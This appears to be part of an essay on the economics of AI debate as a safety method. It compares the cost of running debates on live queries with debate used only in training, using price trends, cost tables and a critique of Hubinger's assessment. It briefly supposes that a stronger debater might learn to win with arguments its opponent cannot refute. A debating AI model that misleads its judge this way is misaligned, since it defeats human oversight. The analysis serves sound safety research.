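*AI Token Futures Market (2026)* describes severe price competition among AI providers. It reports that the output price of GPT-4-level models fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $1.50 in early 2025. It attributes part of the fall to price wars and argues that providers with spare capacity are selling below marginal cost to win customers. A provider already losing money on each direct answer would find it hard to add the cost of a debate.

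The price studies suggest that competitive pressure on prices is milder. Gundlach and colleagues compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, which already sell at close to the cost of running them because anyone can run them. Prices of proprietary models fell only slightly faster, so shrinking profit margins seem to explain a small part of the decline. More efficient algorithms explain a larger part, cutting prices by about a factor of three each year. In Zhu's data, sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model by much. Most of the improvement came from companies releasing better models at similar prices.

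If companies compete mainly on quality, a rival that skips debate can spend the savings on a larger model or longer reasoning and offer visibly better answers instead of lower prices. Customers seem willing to accept rising costs for better answers, since frontier models have become more expensive to run even as older levels of performance have become cheaper. High cost alone therefore doesn't make debate hard to sell, because buyers will pay for extra computation when they can see how it benefits them.

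The pressure also depends on how much debate the developer runs. Suppose competition fixes the price of an answer at 7 cents, and the direct answer costs 2.8 cents to produce. (The price is an assumption.)

| What the developer debates | Cost per query | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.028 | 60% |
| Six-turn debate on 1% of queries of average length | $0.031 | 56% |
| Short criticism and verdict on every query | $0.059 | 16% |
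| Six-turn debate on every query | $0.280 | Loss of $0.21 |

A company could probably accept a margin of 56%, and might accept 16% for a specialised product, but no company could sustain a loss of three times the price it charges. The third step is therefore convincing if every query gets a long debate, but weak if only a few carefully chosen queries are debated.

### Which safety costs developers will bear

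Developers accept some costs for safety, but the type of cost matters here. Large companies already screen conversations for certain kinds of dangerous content. If the screening model costs a tenth as much as the main one, reading every prompt and answer adds about 4% to the bill. This is the closest precedent for a debate per query, because the company pays for it on each answer and most users never notice the benefit. But a company's willingness to pay 4% more is weak evidence that it would pay the 900% that a six-turn debate would add.

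Delaying a release costs a company revenue for a few weeks or months but doesn't make its product more expensive to run afterwards. A company that postpones a model over safety concerns has shown that it will give up money, perhaps a lot of it, but it hasn't accepted a permanent disadvantage. A one-off delay is therefore more like the cost of debate training than the cost of debate at inference time.

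When a company weakens a promise to pause development because its rivals won't pause, it shows that competition can override a safety commitment. This is only indirect evidence that competition would push developers away from debate at inference time, because a pause threatens a company's research lead, while running debates mainly threatens its profit margins. A company might refuse to pause but still run debates, particularly for a few high-stakes uses.

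If the law makes every company pay for outside audits, none can undercut the others by avoiding them. Such a law would support running debate on each query only if the auditors checked what happens in deployment. If they only tested models before release, the law would favour debate training, since its effects would already be present in the model being tested.

### What Hubinger's assessment leaves out

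Hubinger's overview rates debate favourably on performance competitiveness. He assesses a version with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. That copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. With cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a polynomial-time judge of the correct answer to any problem in NEXP. This class includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, so it extends well beyond the NP problems that he says two rival proposals can reach.

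He adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong and that the practical difference between NP and NEXP might be very small. The theorem also leaves out most of the cost when debate is deployed, because it limits the judge's work but not the debaters', and the judge accounts for less than four of the 28 cents in the worked example. It concerns which questions debate could answer, which is only part of whether a debated system could compete.

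This omission makes sense because Hubinger had in mind a scheme that uses debate only during training, so each later answer costs about as much as any other direct answer. His assessment supports debate training, but it can't show that a company could afford to run debates on live queries.

Hubinger is more doubtful about the cost of training. He is encouraged that systems became very strong at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves. But like Irving and colleagues, he worries that the need for human judgement limits how much training data a developer can collect. He sees the same possible remedy, a model that predicts the judge's verdicts, but warns that it could raise new concerns about safety and competitiveness. Competition may therefore push developers away from debate in training too, if rivals can train faster without it.

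### Whether a safe but expensive system would help

Hubinger wants proposals to be competitive as well as safe because doing nothing is also safe, in the sense that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the danger from anyone else. Similarly, a company that uses debate to check every action its own agents take won't prevent a disaster if its rivals' agents are powerful enough to cause one and nobody debates their actions. On this view, safety without competitiveness is useful mainly to a company with a very large lead.

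Opponents of this view think the top one or two projects might be months ahead of the rest, perhaps more than a year, and could use a slow but trustworthy system during that time. If debate isn't itself dangerous, they see little harm in trying it and improving it later. The main objection to this reply is that the other projects may not be so far behind, since many companies are likely to have valuable systems before anyone has an extremely powerful one.

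The price trends let us roughly compare the cost of debate with a developer's lead over its rivals. If the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in a year, a company whose use of debate multiplies its costs by 10 charges what its rivals would have charged a year earlier. The table shows this calculation for different multiples, using the range from Gundlach and colleagues and the slower rate from Zhu.

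| Use of debate | Cost multiple | Prices fall tenfold a year | Prices fall fivefold a year | Prices fall 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-turn debate on 1% of queries | 1.09 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 months |
| Short criticism on every query | 2.1 | 4 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Six-turn debate on every query | 10 | 12 months | 17 months | 4.5 years |

A lead of a few months could therefore offset the cost of selective debate, and possibly that of a short criticism, but probably not that of a full debate on every query. These figures cover only price. A company whose agents take five times as long to finish their work would also progress more slowly in research, however cheap tokens became.

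Competitiveness also matters for safety, because debate depends on each model being able to expose the other's lies. If one debater is much stronger, training may teach it to win with arguments that its opponent can't refute. An uncompetitive overseer would then make the system unsafe as well as unattractive. But the debaters only need to be well matched with each other, which a company could in principle achieve while lagging behind its rivals. To do so, it might have to hold the stronger model back, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

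Developers who run debates on live queries are limited in where they can save money. Replacing the opponent with a small, cheap model would bring the cost closer to a rival developer's, but the small model might be unable to challenge the main one. Debating fewer queries would also cut the cost, and it would keep the two sides evenly matched.

### Other ways out of the pressure

Even if a developer can't afford a full debate on every query, the fourth step doesn't follow, because the developer has options besides moving debate into training or dropping it. It can limit debate to dangerous actions, shorten it to one criticism, or sell it as part of an expensive plan, as Perplexity does with its council. Selling debate helps only customers who choose to pay, so that option would suit investment research better than preventing misuse.

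Competition is only one explanation for developers' preference for using debate in training rather than at inference. Irving and colleagues planned in 2018 to have models give their answers at test time without debating them, years before companies were competing to sell chatbots. A monopolist handling a billion queries a day would also want to save 25 cents on each. Developers have good technical reasons to hesitate too, since weak judges often fail to benefit from a debate and a simple vote can match peer debate for less money. The absence of a commercial product that debates live queries is therefore poor evidence that competition has prevented one.

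Competition probably matters more to the choice between debate training and no debate at all. Training adds little to the price of each answer, but it can delay a release, and buyers can't see most of the safety it adds. If training also makes the model more accurate, as it did by about two percentage points in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the developer can show the improvement on a benchmark and charge for it, a commercial advantage that debate used purely as a safeguard lacks.

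A rule requiring every company to run debates on certain actions would remove much of the competitive advantage of skipping debate. The regulator would also have to set a minimum standard for the debates, because otherwise the cheapest way to comply would be to have a small model write a one-sentence objection and an even smaller one give the verdict. The regulator could instead require each company to block a minimum share of faults planted by an outside tester, while rejecting no more than a set share of sound answers. Companies would then look for the cheapest way to meet that standard, and some might do it without debate.
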